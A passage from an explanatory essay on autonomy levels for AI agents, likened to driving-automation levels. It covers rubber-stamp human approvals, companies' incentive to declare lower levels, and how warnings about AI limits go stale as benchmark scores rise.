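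Specialists do not agree about the top of the scale either. *Defining AI Agents* repeats a 2025 judgement that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, while Feng, McDonald and Zhang had already placed existing systems at Level 5. They probably disagree about what "fully autonomous" means, since an agent that finishes a project without human involvement can still depend on people to choose the project.

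Like Level 2 in cars, Level 4 depends for its safety on a person who has little to do. Feng, McDonald and Zhang ask how designers can prevent "meaningless approvals". An approver who clicks yes every time is in effect an observer, although the product is still labelled Level 4. The level also does not show how much harm a careless approval can do. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) separates who approves an action from whether anyone can undo it. A user might approve deleting a file that has a backup, then approve sending an email that nobody can take back.

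If rules come to depend on these levels, companies will have a reason to declare a lower one. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which companies can use to rate the risk of agents they build, already adopts the scale and calls for stricter controls at higher levels. A company may be able to turn a Level 5 agent into a Level 4 one just by adding an "approve" button, so a regulator would need to check how often people refuse approval.

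### When a warning goes out of date

Warning people about limits can teach them to underestimate a system, as DeGuzman's long list briefly did. This risk is greater for AI than for cars, because the models improve quickly. Humanity's Last Exam is a test of expert knowledge whose makers rejected any question that the leading models of the time could answer. When it came out in early 2025, OpenAI's o1 scored 8% and GPT-4o 2.7%. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (January 2026) explains that the makers built the test to produce low scores, but a reader who remembers only the title now has the wrong idea. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools.

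Other limits have disappeared as fast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models could reproduce the results of published research about 20% of the time in 2024, on a test called CORE-Bench, and scored close to the maximum fifteen months later. The makers of SimpleBench, a quiz of everyday reasoning and trick questions, used to claim that ordinary people beat every model, based on nine people's average score of 83.7%, but have since crossed the claim out.

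Underestimating a system can do harm, but how much depends on the system. A driver who leaves a Level 2 system switched off loses some convenience and, on the crash evidence so far, little or no safety. Someone who refuses a robotaxi and drives instead may be giving up a real reduction in risk. Correcting the mistake may not change people's minds, however. Between 2022 and 2026, vehicle owners' understanding of automation improved, but their comfort with it did not change.

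The objection applies most to lists of failures. "You are responsible for checking this" stays true as a model improves, as long as its answers can still be wrong and nobody else is checking them. It becomes false only when responsibilities change, for example when a company takes over the supervision or shows that none is needed. Repeating it then would overstate the user's responsibility, like telling a robotaxi passenger to watch the road. A company that follows the rule must also say when nobody needs to check.

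Reports of AI failures should include the date, the name of the model and the conditions of the test. A reader in 2028 is more likely to check whether a claim is still true if it says "In November 2026, most of the leading models' errors on one set of easy questions involved pictures" than if it says "AI cannot read pictures."
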